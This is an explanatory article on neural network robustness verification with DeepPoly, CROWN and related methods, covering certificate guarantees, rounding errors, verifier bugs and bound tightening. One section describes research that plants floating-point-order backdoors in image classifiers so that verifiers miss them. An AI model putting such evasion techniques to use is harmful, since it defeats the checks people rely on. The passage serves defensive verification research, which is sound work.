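The computation starts with the identity matrix when bounding a hidden layer, and with a matrix whose rows subtract one score from another when bounding margins. In the example, the margin matrix is the single row (1, −1). The last layer has weight rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and biases 1 and 0, so the first multiplication gives the row (1, 0) and the constant 1. The second entry is 0 because the coefficients of x₁₀ in the two scores cancel.

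Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, use this form to run DeepPoly on graphics processors. In a convolutional network, most coefficients are zero because each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer, so they multiply only the coefficients for the blocks of neurons involved. In one example, a single neuron's bounds involve a 3 × 3 × 2 block one layer back and a 4 × 4 × 2 block two layers back. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, determine from the network's architecture which coefficients can be nonzero before the numerical analysis begins, and run DeepPoly on networks with millions of neurons.

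### The last step over an Lp ball

After the last substitution before the inputs, each bound has the form a·x + c, where a is a vector of coefficients. For a box, DeepPoly inserts the appropriate end point of each input. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that also covers other shapes. An Lp ball around x₀ contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε, where

‖d‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and p is at least 1. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity ball is the box used so far. Over any Lp ball,

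min (a·x + c) = a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q,
max (a·x + c) = a·x₀ + c + ε‖a‖_q,

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula comes from Hölder's inequality, |a·d| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖d‖ₚ, which limits how much a perturbation d can change a linear expression. Some perturbation of size ε reaches the limit, so this step loses nothing.

For an L-infinity ball, q is 1, and the worst change is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The upper bound of x₁₁ was x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4. With x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, the formula gives 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, as before. Over the L2 ball of radius 1, the same expression is at most 4 + √1.25, or about 5.12.

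A new analysis for the L2 ball would give an even tighter bound, because the smaller region also narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons. Both x₃ and x₄ then lie between −√2 and √2, which lowers the upper line of each ReLU. The upper bound of x₇ falls from 3 to about 2.41.

Substitution can continue past the network's inputs if something simpler determines them. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) verify a network that reconstructs images from wireless signals. An error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates all the signal's symbols by the same angle. Separate intervals for the symbols do not capture this shared rotation. Le and colleagues place the rotation before the network as a linear layer with two inputs, which lowered the median certified bound on the reconstruction error by up to 41%.

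### The relation to CROWN

Zhang and colleagues independently developed the same backward computation in 2018. Like DeepPoly, their method, CROWN, uses the sign of the coefficient to choose between the two lines around an activation function. It keeps one set of matrices for upper bounds and another for lower bounds. In Fast-Lin, the two final coefficient matrices are identical because the lines are parallel.

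CROWN uses the bounds to find the largest ε it can certify, rather than to check a fixed ε. This largest ε is the distance reported in its experiments. No simple formula gives it, because changing ε changes the ranges of the hidden neurons and therefore the lines. CROWN finds it by binary search, recomputing all the bounds for each trial value.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) places both methods in a common framework with Fast-Lin and DeepZ. All four keep one lower and one upper linear bound for each activation and substitute these bounds layer by layer.

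Later authors often treat DeepPoly and CROWN as one method. LeCates and Wu use the names interchangeably, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) calls DeepPoly "mathematically identical to CROWN". The substitution procedure is the same in both, as are the bounds for most ReLUs, but the original lines for sigmoid and tanh differ, as does the ReLU slope at u = −l.

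The twelve-neuron network happens to contain this tie, and the choice decides the proof. CROWN's rule uses the lower bounds x₅ ≥ x₃ and x₆ ≥ x₄, so back-substitution gives x₇ ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. The ReLU for x₉ then has the input range [−2, 3] and counts as unstable. Its lower line has slope 1, and the margin bound becomes

x₁₃ = x₉ + 1 ≥ x₇ + 1 ≥ 2x₁ + 1 ≥ −1,

which proves nothing. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) uses the same toy network to illustrate back-substitution with DeepZ, whose lower lines for x₅ and x₆ have slope 1/2. Carrying that calculation through to the margin gives a lower bound of 0.25, enough for a proof. The slopes 0, 1/2 and 1 enclose equal areas at x₅ and x₆, yet they lead to margin bounds of 1, 0.25 and −1. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, so the differing conventions matter little in practice.

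### Stopping the substitution early

Tracing every neuron back to the inputs becomes expensive in deep networks. The 2019 paper offers two ways to save work: an analyst can restrict full substitution to selected neurons, or stop at some layer and insert that layer's concrete bounds. Both are sound, because every intermediate expression is already a valid bound. The possible stopping points for the upper bound of x₇ are:

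| Last neurons in the expression | Upper bound of x₇ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x₅, x₆ | x₅ + x₆ | 4 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 | 4 |
| x₁, x₂ | x₁ + 2 | 3 |

Here the whole gain comes from the last substitution, but Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, found experimentally that the gains generally shrink as substitution goes further back, which favours stopping early in deep networks.

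Substituting further back can even loosen the bounds. Zhong and colleagues analyse the same twelve-neuron network but use slope 1 at the ties, while keeping 0 as the concrete lower bound of each ReLU output. For x₈, stopping at x₅ and x₆ gives the range [−2, 2], substituting back to x₃ and x₄ gives [−4, 4], and continuing to the inputs gives [−3, 3]. They therefore compute candidate bounds at every layer and keep the tightest lower and upper bounds, as do Müller and colleagues. The formal definition in the 2019 paper uses only the result of the last substitution.

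Zhong and colleagues also save work by dividing the network into blocks and storing the bounds of each block's last neurons in terms of its first neurons, so later substitutions can skip the layers between. In the example, this raises the upper bound of x₁₁ from 5.5 to 6. The bound contains x₇ + 0.5x₈, which equals 1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆. Layer-by-layer substitution collects the x₆ terms before replacing them. The stored bounds instead use the upper bound of x₆ inside x₇ and its lower bound inside x₈, although x₆ has only one value at a time.

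Müller and colleagues avoid unnecessary substitutions by running interval propagation first and skipping back-substitution for any ReLU input whose sign the intervals already determine. For example, the intervals put x₇ between 0 and 4, so its ReLU is always on. Back-substitution would tighten the upper limit to 3, but that would not change the symbolic bounds of x₉, and later substitutions use only those bounds.

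CROWN-IBP, a variant of CROWN, goes further and uses intervals for all hidden ReLU inputs, so it runs back-substitution only once, from the outputs. Its bounds are usually tighter than those of interval propagation but looser than DeepPoly's, and the amount of computation grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. With DeepPoly's choice of slopes, this single pass is enough for the twelve-neuron network. The intervals already show that x₉ = x₇, and the margin again has a lower bound of 1.

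## What a DeepPoly certificate guarantees

A DeepPoly certificate is a proof about one network N with fixed weights, one sample x, one distance ε and one class k. For every other class j, the analysis computes a number mⱼ for which

N(x′)ₖ − N(x′)ⱼ ≥ mⱼ for every x′ in B(x, ε).

If every mⱼ is positive, and the arithmetic and the verifier's code are sound, N gives the label k to every input in B(x, ε). This guarantee is deterministic. For the twelve-neuron network, x is (0, 0), ε is 1, k is the first label and the only margin bound is 1.

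When DeepPoly fails to prove robustness, its bounds may still prove something weaker. Suppose that, for an image of a 7, a digit classifier has positive lower bounds on eight of its nine margins, but not on the margin over class 1. Then the classifier labels every input in the region as 7 or 1.

### Inputs, labels and weights outside the guarantee

The certificate also holds for any region inside the box, so a proof for ε = 0.1 covers ε = 0.05. It covers the L2 ball of radius ε, because no single pixel can change by more than the L2 distance. It doesn't cover larger L2 balls, because they extend outside the box. Changing a single pixel by 2ε leaves the box, even though the corners of the box around an MNIST image are at L2 distance 28ε from the centre (√784 = 28).

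Rotating an image slightly can greatly change the pixels along the edges of a digit, so a box with a small ε may not contain the rotated image. To certify rotations, Singh and colleagues first bound each pixel over a range of angles, then run DeepPoly on the box that these bounds form. If the box is too large for DeepPoly to prove robustness, they split the range and certify each part. The certificate covers only the angles in that range.

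A proof for one image covers a second image only if the second one's whole perturbation region lies inside the first box.

A certificate also does not show that the label is right. Singh and colleagues call a network robust on a region if it gives all inputs there the same label, which it can do even around an image it misclassifies. They avoided this case in their experiments by testing only images that the network classified correctly. The twelve-neuron network is an extreme example of robustness without accuracy. Its margin is x₉ + 1, which is always positive because x₉ is a ReLU output and therefore never negative. The network gives every possible input the first label, so it is robust on every region but useless as a classifier.

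Finally, the proof depends on every weight and bias. If retraining changed the bias of x₁₁ from 1 to −1, the margin would become x₉ − 1. Even at the unperturbed input (0, 0), where x₉ is 0, the margin would be −1 and the network would assign the other label. After a smaller change, a new proof might succeed.

### "Unknown" answers and the percentage verified

DeepPoly may answer "unknown" only because its approximation is too coarse, so this answer is not evidence that an attack exists. To show that a network is not robust, someone must find an input in the region that gets a different label.

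ETH Zurich's SRI Lab distributes DeepPoly in its ERAN software, which reports one of three outcomes. ERAN prints "Verified safe" if it proves the network robust around the input. If the proof fails, it searches for an adversarial example and prints "Verified unsafe" if it finds one. Otherwise it prints "Failed", and the network may or may not be robust there.

The third group can be large. The lab lists results for a network with six layers of 100 neurons on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, with ε = 0.026. The network classified 960 images correctly. A refined version of DeepPoly certified 510 of them, and no verifier could certify more than 842. At least 118 of the 960 were therefore not robust, and 332 remained undecided.

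A "percentage verified" is thus a lower bound on the share of tested images around which the network is robust. The percentage also depends on which images are in the denominator. ERAN divides by the number of correctly classified images, which gives 53% in this example. Other researchers divide by the number of all test images, which would give 51% here, and call the result certified accuracy.

The difference is greater for less accurate networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, in which one benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to certify. The table below gives figures for two of these networks, from 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 2/255. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, which adds case splitting to CROWN's bounds and has won the contest every year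 since 2021. It had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified images, and the true share of robust images must lie between the certified share and this total.

| Network | Correctly classified | Certified | Timed out | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

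Dividing by the number of correctly classified images would raise the first network's rate from 66% to 79%. The two networks' ranges also overlap. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but so many of its images timed out that it may be the more robust of the two.

The pass rate is also less precise when fewer images are tested. Singh and colleagues used the first 100 images of each test set. If a network passes on about half of 100 randomly chosen images, the standard error of the pass rate is 5 percentage points. Even a pass rate of 100% would not guarantee anything about the next image. An operator could run the verifier on each new input, but without the correct label they would learn at most that the network's label is stable around that input.

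### Rounding inside the verifier

The soundness proofs in the previous sections assume exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. A small rounding error in the wrong direction can make a valid bound false.

For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 0.5, the upper line is y ≤ (x + 1)/3. A computer that kept only three decimal places would store this as 0.333x + 0.333. At x = 0.5, the stored line gives 0.4995 but the ReLU outputs 0.5, so the line is no longer an upper bound. With 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, the error is far smaller, but it can still change the verdict when a margin is close to zero.

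Singh and colleagues solve this by replacing each coefficient with an interval that contains the exact value. In the example, both coefficients become [0.333, 0.334], and the expression's largest value at x = 0.5 is 0.501, which is a valid upper bound. Every addition, multiplication and division then works on intervals and rounds the lower end of the result towards −∞ and the upper end towards +∞.

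Back-substitution depends on the sign of each coefficient, but an interval coefficient such as [−0.001, 0.002] contains both negative and positive values. DeepPoly handles this case separately by replacing the neuron with its concrete bounds. For example, if the neuron lies in [0, 3], its smallest possible contribution is −0.001 × 3 = −0.003, so DeepPoly adds −0.003, rounded down, to the lower bound.

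The sigmoid and tanh rules need a further check because rounding can tilt a bounding line enough to make it cross the curve. Singh and colleagues say this happens frequently for small perturbations. When DeepPoly detects a crossing, it uses the constant bounds g(l) and g(u), rounded outward.

These changes reduce precision somewhat, but they ensure that DeepPoly's computed margin bounds hold for the exact, real-valued network. Singh and colleagues point out that Reluplex and Fast-Lin lack this protection. According to ERAN's documentation, all its analyses are sound under floating-point arithmetic except the parts of RefineZono and RefinePoly that call an external optimisation solver.

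### Rounding in the deployed network

A bound that holds for the exact network may not hold for the network that a computer runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact outputs, and practically sound if it also bounds every output that the deployed network can produce.

The two differ because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. Let ω = 2^53. Above ω, 64-bit floating-point numbers can represent only even integers, so a computer rounds ω + 1 back to ω. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. If the hardware adds them in that order, every step is exact and the result is 512. If it starts with ω instead, each added 1 is lost to rounding, and the result after subtracting ω is 0.

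Whether DeepPoly's outward rounding covers the deployed network's result depends on the order in which the verifier adds the terms. If the verifier adds from left to right, no step needs rounding, so its interval is [512, 512], which contains the exact sum but not the 0 that the other order produces. If it starts with ω, it rounds each step outward and gets [0, 1024], which includes both results.

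Szász and colleagues used such sums to build attacks. To a convolutional MNIST network trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.1, they added a neuron that controls a backdoor and whose output depends on how the computer evaluates a sum. The network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly when the backdoor is closed, but only 0.11% when it is open. They tried the three order-based networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of processor (CPU and GPU) and two batch sizes (1 and 10 images). They then ran DeepPoly, in 64-bit arithmetic on a CPU, on the first 100 MNIST test images.

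| Network | Sum in the added neuron | Where the backdoor opened | Did DeepPoly detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 32-bit arithmetic | No |
| Order1 | ω/4 four times, 1, −ω/4 four times, all repeated 15 times | 5 of 8 environments | Yes |
| Order2 | 2/512 added 512 times, then ω − ω | 1 of 8 environments | Yes |
| Order3 | 1 added 512 times, then ω − ω | None of the 8 | No |

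The precision attack, the simplest, uses a sum that is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepPoly analysed the network with 64-bit numbers, so its analysis did not cover the 0, although many networks run with 32-bit numbers. In Order1, changing the number of images processed at once is enough to change the order of a sum. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

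Every other verifier in the study also missed the precision and Order3 attacks. DeepPoly did better than several of them on Order2, but Szász and colleagues attribute such successes to luck, such as a verifier happening to use wider intervals or a different order of addition. DeepPoly also detected an older attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits numerical errors in optimisation solvers. RefinePoly, which combines DeepPoly with such a solver, missed it, consistent with the exception in ERAN's documentation.

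These results matter most when the person supplying the network may be dishonest, because the attacks rely on enormous weights that ordinary training would not produce. In an ordinary network, changing the order of addition usually changes the scores only slightly, so the main concern is a margin very close to zero. Order3's backdoor was not triggered in any tested environment, but a practically sound verifier would still need to account for it because some permitted order of addition would trigger it.

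Closing the gap requires knowledge of the deployed system. If its order of operations is fixed and known, a verifier can follow the same order with the same precision and rounding rules, and its interval bounds will cover the deployed result. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not always give that order, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. As an alternative, they mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.

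Rounding also affects how researchers judge each other's verifiers. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region and recomputed the output with one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software. A counterexample that works only within an output tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. The organisers acknowledge that no rule can settle these borderline cases for every implementation. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues that targets floating-point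 errors. On that benchmark, 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong.

### Errors in the verifier's code

A verifier can also be wrong because of bugs in its code. These bugs are hard to notice because, if nobody finds a counterexample to a claimed proof, the claim may be true or the counterexample may just be hard to find.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance. For each selected sample, they trained the network to mislabel a random point near the edge of the perturbation region and to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They kept a counterexample only if strong attacks failed to find it, including one that took 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starts. This produced 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and any claim to have proved robustness for one of these 206 cases must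 be false.

Three of the four verifiers they tested made false claims:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its average. On one of these networks, which had nine hidden counterexamples, both tools "proved" robustness in all nine cases with one setting. With another setting, α,β-CROWN did so in six cases and NeuralSAT in three.
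- The 2023 version of Marabou made false claims in 29 of 30 cases on one tanh network and two small vision transformers.
- PyRAT made no false claims, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou, which does not support the transformers.

Zhou and colleagues traced the average-pooling errors to auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Its code handled only windows that don't overlap, and it produced wrong bounds without warning when they did. The developers have since fixed it. The cause of Marabou's errors is less clear, but its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem on other vision transformers in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Marabou first computed DeepPoly-style bounds and then passed the problem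 to Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

The study did not include ERAN, so it is not direct evidence about DeepPoly's own code. None of the tools made a false claim on the fully connected networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, which are the kinds that DeepPoly's users most often analyse. Still, the average-pooling bug is relevant to any verifier of this type, because the mathematics of linear bounds was sound and the mistake was in the code that applied it to one kind of layer.

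VNN-COMP has since adopted the benchmark. In the version described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance has a counterexample, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 94% of the time.

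Verification tools still produce incorrect results. In the main part of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN had 1 incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones, while NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect and 2,637 correct. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that resembles DeepPoly most closely because it uses CROWN's bounds without case splitting, had 14 incorrect and 1,551 correct. The incorrect results also include cases in which a tool reported a violation without supplying a counterexample, so the number of false proofs may be lower.

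One safeguard that takes little computation is to run the network on sampled inputs from the region and check that every neuron stays within its computed bounds. ACT, another tool in the 2026 contest, does this. A single value outside its bounds reveals an error, but passing the check does not prove that the code is correct. Verifiers could provide a stronger safeguard by producing proofs that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the contest.

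### Variation between training seeds

Even if every certificate is correct, the percentage verified applies to only one set of weights. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Le and Cao tested how much the percentage changes when only the seed changes.

They trained ten small four-layer residual networks on MNIST and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They trained another ten to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84%. For each network, they ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the ten seeds for some of the distances they tested.

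| Dataset | ε | Mean percentage certified | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.057 percentage points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. Yet the certified percentage differed by as much as 83 points between two MNIST networks.

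Part of the reason is that the certified percentage is very sensitive to ε in this range. On MNIST, the mean falls by about 30 points each time ε rises by 0.001. If one seed's network tolerates perturbations 0.001 larger than another's, that alone could account for a difference of about 30 points at ε = 0.007. So the networks may differ only moderately in the size of perturbation they tolerate, even though the percentage certified at any one ε differs greatly.

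Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves and compared each network's results on them. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 at every ε, so some seeds produced networks that were easier to certify. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. Much of the variation there may come from the small number of images, since chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 percentage points with 100 images. Choosing the seed with the best score on the Mars images would be a poor strategy, because the advantage might not carry over to other images.

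The study covers only ten seeds, one architecture and one verifier, α,β-CROWN, which is more precise than DeepPoly. It counts timeouts as failures, so some of the variation may reflect how hard the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are. Le and Cao also compare their standard deviations with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below the variation on MNIST. But Le and Cao used ordinary training for their networks, and networks trained specifically for certification may vary less.

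Retraining usually starts from the network's existing weights, so it may change the certified percentage less than training from a new seed would. But similar accuracy before and after retraining is no evidence that the certified percentage has stayed the same. Le and Cao's MNIST networks differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy and by tens of points in certified robustness, so engineers need to measure the certified percentage again on the new weights.

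## Why robust inputs can go unproven, and how bounds are tightened

In a network of affine and ReLU layers, DeepPoly loses precision only at unstable neurons. If every ReLU is always on or always off over the perturbation region, the network is a single linear function there, and back-substitution finds the exact minimum of each margin.

The number of unstable neurons depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. For every number z,

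z = max(0, z − 1) − max(0, 1 − z) + 1.

Suppose z lies in [0, 2]. A layer that computes max(0, z) outputs exactly z, because its ReLU is always on. A layer that computes the right-hand side gives the same result, but both of its ReLUs are unstable, so DeepPoly can only bound the result between 0.5z and 0.5z + 1. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, makes stable neurons in existing networks unstable, which makes the property harder to verify without changing the function the networks compute.

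### How the errors arise

When DeepPoly chooses λ by area, it ignores the margin it has to prove. A network with one input shows the effect. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x + 1), and let the margin be

m = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.75.

Since x + 1 is never negative, h₂ equals x + 1. The margin is therefore max(0, x) − 0.5x + 0.25, which equals |x|/2 + 0.25. It is never below 0.25, so the network is robust.

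The coefficient of h₁ is positive, so DeepPoly replaces h₁ with its lower line λx:

m ≥ (λ − 0.5)x + 0.25 ≥ 0.25 − |λ − 0.5|.

The bound is −0.25 with λ = 0 or λ = 1, so the proof fails, but with λ = 0.5 it is 0.25, the true minimum. All three slopes give the same area, so the area rule can't be used to choose between them. DeepZ and Fast-Lin, whose parallel lines have slope 0.5 on this range, would prove the claim.

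The loss of precision grows with ε. On the smaller region [−ε, ε], DeepPoly's bound is 0.25 − 0.5ε, so it proves robustness only for ε below 0.5, although the true minimum stays at 0.25. In Singh and colleagues' 2019 experiments, every verifier proved fewer properties as ε increased. However, some of that decline comes from properties that became false, since larger regions are more likely to contain adversarial examples.

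DeepPoly also bounds each unstable neuron separately, so its upper bound on x₅ + x₆ in the twelve-neuron network is 3, although the true maximum is 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, x₅ and x₆ both equal 1, but the upper line for each gives 1.5.

Errors in one layer cause further errors in the next. An example network from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, contains the quantity

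v = x₁ + x₂ − max(0, x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. It equals the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂, so it is never negative. DeepPoly replaces the ReLU with its upper line, 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, and gets

v ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5.

If the next layer applies a ReLU to v, DeepPoly treats that ReLU as unstable and approximates it too, even though it is always on. In a deep network, this can happen at every layer.

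### Optimising the slopes

Any slope λ between 0 and 1 is sound, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best margin bound. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent. It computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. According to Ladner and colleagues, α-CROWN optimises the bounds of hidden neurons and of the final layer together.

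In the one-input example, the bound starts at −0.25 when λ = 0 and rises by 0.1 each time λ rises by 0.1. After three steps, λ is 0.3 and the bound is 0.05, which is enough for a proof. The bound is still valid if the search stops before reaching the best slope.

Different margins can need different slopes. Suppose the same network has a third class, and the margin over it is h₁ + 0.25. The lower bound of this margin is 0.25 − λ, so proving it positive requires λ below 0.25, while proving the first margin requires λ between 0.25 and 0.75. No single slope proves both, so the verifier has to optimise the slopes separately for each margin. Each optimisation step repeats the bound computation and computes a gradient, which makes the method many times slower than a single pass.

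Optimising λ does not tighten the lower bound of v, because that bound depends on the upper line of the ReLU, which has no adjustable slope.

### Linear and integer programming

DeepPoly discards one of the triangle's two lower edges to keep substitution fast. A linear program can keep both, and the solver minimises the margin subject to all the inequalities at once. In the one-input example, the constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x give a minimum of 0.25.

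If the ranges of the hidden neurons are the same, this linear program gives exactly the bound that the best slopes would give. This follows from linear-programming duality, where the weights on the two lower edges correspond to λ. α-CROWN can do better than the linear program only because it also tightens those ranges. For v, the linear program still gives −0.5, because the triangle has the same upper edge as DeepPoly's shape.

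A mixed-integer linear program removes this error. It gives each unstable ReLU an extra variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. This encoding is exact, so the solver finds that the minimum of v is 0. The next ReLU is then stable and needs no approximation.

Singh and colleagues built this idea into RefineZono, which combines DeepZ with a solver. To tighten a layer of p neurons, it solves 2p problems, a minimisation and a maximisation for each neuron. Integer programs become slow to solve deeper in the network, so RefineZono uses them for the early layers, linear programs for later ones, and plain DeepZ for the rest. It also sets time limits, because a solver that stops early can still return a valid bound. When refining every neuron would take too long, it skips those already known to be off and prioritises those with wide ranges and large outgoing weights.

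RefineZono can be much faster than a purely exact method. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, an earlier integer-programming verifier by Tjeng and colleagues did not finish within several days on images that RefineZono verified in 14 minutes each. DeepPoly is much faster still, taking about a second per image on a network of this size.

The same refinement works for DeepPoly, because its ReLU rule also depends on the ranges of the inputs. ERAN offers this combination as RefinePoly.

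### Bounding several neurons together

The triangle is the tightest convex shape around a single ReLU, so methods that relax each neuron separately can improve on it only by first narrowing the neuron's range. To address this limit, *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced kPoly, which relaxes groups of k neurons together.

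Their example has the same x₅ and x₆ as the twelve-neuron network, and the claim to prove is that x₅ + 2x₆ never exceeds 4. The claim is true, but DeepPoly's upper bound is 5, and a linear program with the triangle relaxation of both ReLUs also gives 5. Neither method uses the relationship between the two ReLU inputs, x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂. The two inputs cannot both be far from zero, because |x₃| + |x₄| is at most 2 everywhere in the region.

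For any number a, 2·max(0, a) − a = |a|. The relationship can therefore be written as a linear inequality that includes the ReLU outputs:

2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ ≤ 2.

Since x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, this simplifies to x₅ + x₆ ≤ x₁ + 1. Adding the usual upper line for x₆ gives

x₅ + 2x₆ ≤ (x₁ + 1) + (0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1) ≤ 4,

which proves the claim. The same inequality lowers the bound on x₅ + x₆ from 3 to 2, its true maximum.

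kPoly finds such inequalities in four steps:

1. It puts neurons whose triangles have large areas into groups of k.
2. For each group, it uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the ReLU inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 inequalities, or 26 for k = 3.
3. It divides the resulting shape into 2^k pieces, one for each combination of ReLUs being on or off, and computes the smallest convex shape that contains all the pieces.
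4. It gives the inequalities that describe this shape to a linear-programming solver, which tightens the ranges of neurons or bounds the margin.

Relaxing all n neurons in a layer together would give the best convex shape, but it would require combining 2^n pieces, so k, the number of neurons relaxed together, has to stay small. For groups of five, kPoly avoids the full computation by relaxing each of the ten possible subsets of three neurons.

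Singh and colleagues computed the volume of the box that encloses the ten output scores of the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, with ε = 0.015. The volume was 4.5 × 10^14 with single-neuron triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. The volume is the product of ten ranges, so each score's range became, on average, only about five times narrower with pairs and eight times narrower with groups of three.

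The number of proofs also rose. Of 950 correctly classified images, DeepPoly verified 259, RefineZono 316 and kPoly 506. kPoly took an average of 464 seconds per image, while DeepPoly took 0.9. The gain was much smaller on networks trained to resist attacks. On a residual network with over 100,000 neurons, kPoly verified 245 images and DeepPoly 243.

PRIMA, a later method from the same lab at ETH Zurich, replaces the exact convex shapes with approximations that are faster to compute, so it can use many more overlapping groups of neurons. It also handles activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

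### Splitting neurons until the answer is exact

A verifier can also avoid approximating an unstable ReLU by considering its two cases separately. Here, v equals 2x₂ when the ReLU is on (x₁ ≥ x₂) and x₁ + x₂ when it is off. Neither expression can be negative, so v ≥ 0.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is not positive, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates one branch for each case. It closes every branch whose bound is positive and keeps splitting the others. The property holds if all the branches close.

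Each branch comes with a condition, such as z ≥ 0 for the input z of a ReLU. If z is a hidden neuron, this condition can cut diagonally across the input box, and ordinary back-substitution cannot use it. β-CROWN uses it by subtracting βz from the margin, where β ≥ 0. On the branch where z ≥ 0, the subtraction cannot raise the margin, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the margin. On the other branch, β-CROWN adds βz instead. It optimises β in the same way as the slopes.

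In the one-input example, the branch with x ≥ 0 has h₁ = x and the margin 0.5x + 0.25. Without the branch condition, the lower bound over [−1, 1] is still −0.25. Subtracting 0.5x, which is nonnegative on this branch, raises the bound to 0.25. On the other branch, h₁ = 0 and the margin is −0.5x + 0.25, so adding 0.5x also gives a bound of 0.25, and the margin is positive on both branches. Here the verifier could have halved the input interval instead, but the multiplier works for hidden neurons too.

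Splitting n unstable neurons can produce 2^n branches, so the order of splitting matters. NeVer2, a tool in the 2024 contest that Brix and colleagues describe, prioritises splitting neurons that are in early layers or whose relaxations have a large area. α,β-CROWN, which combines the optimised slopes with β-CROWN, also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of values, so the verifier can close branches sooner.

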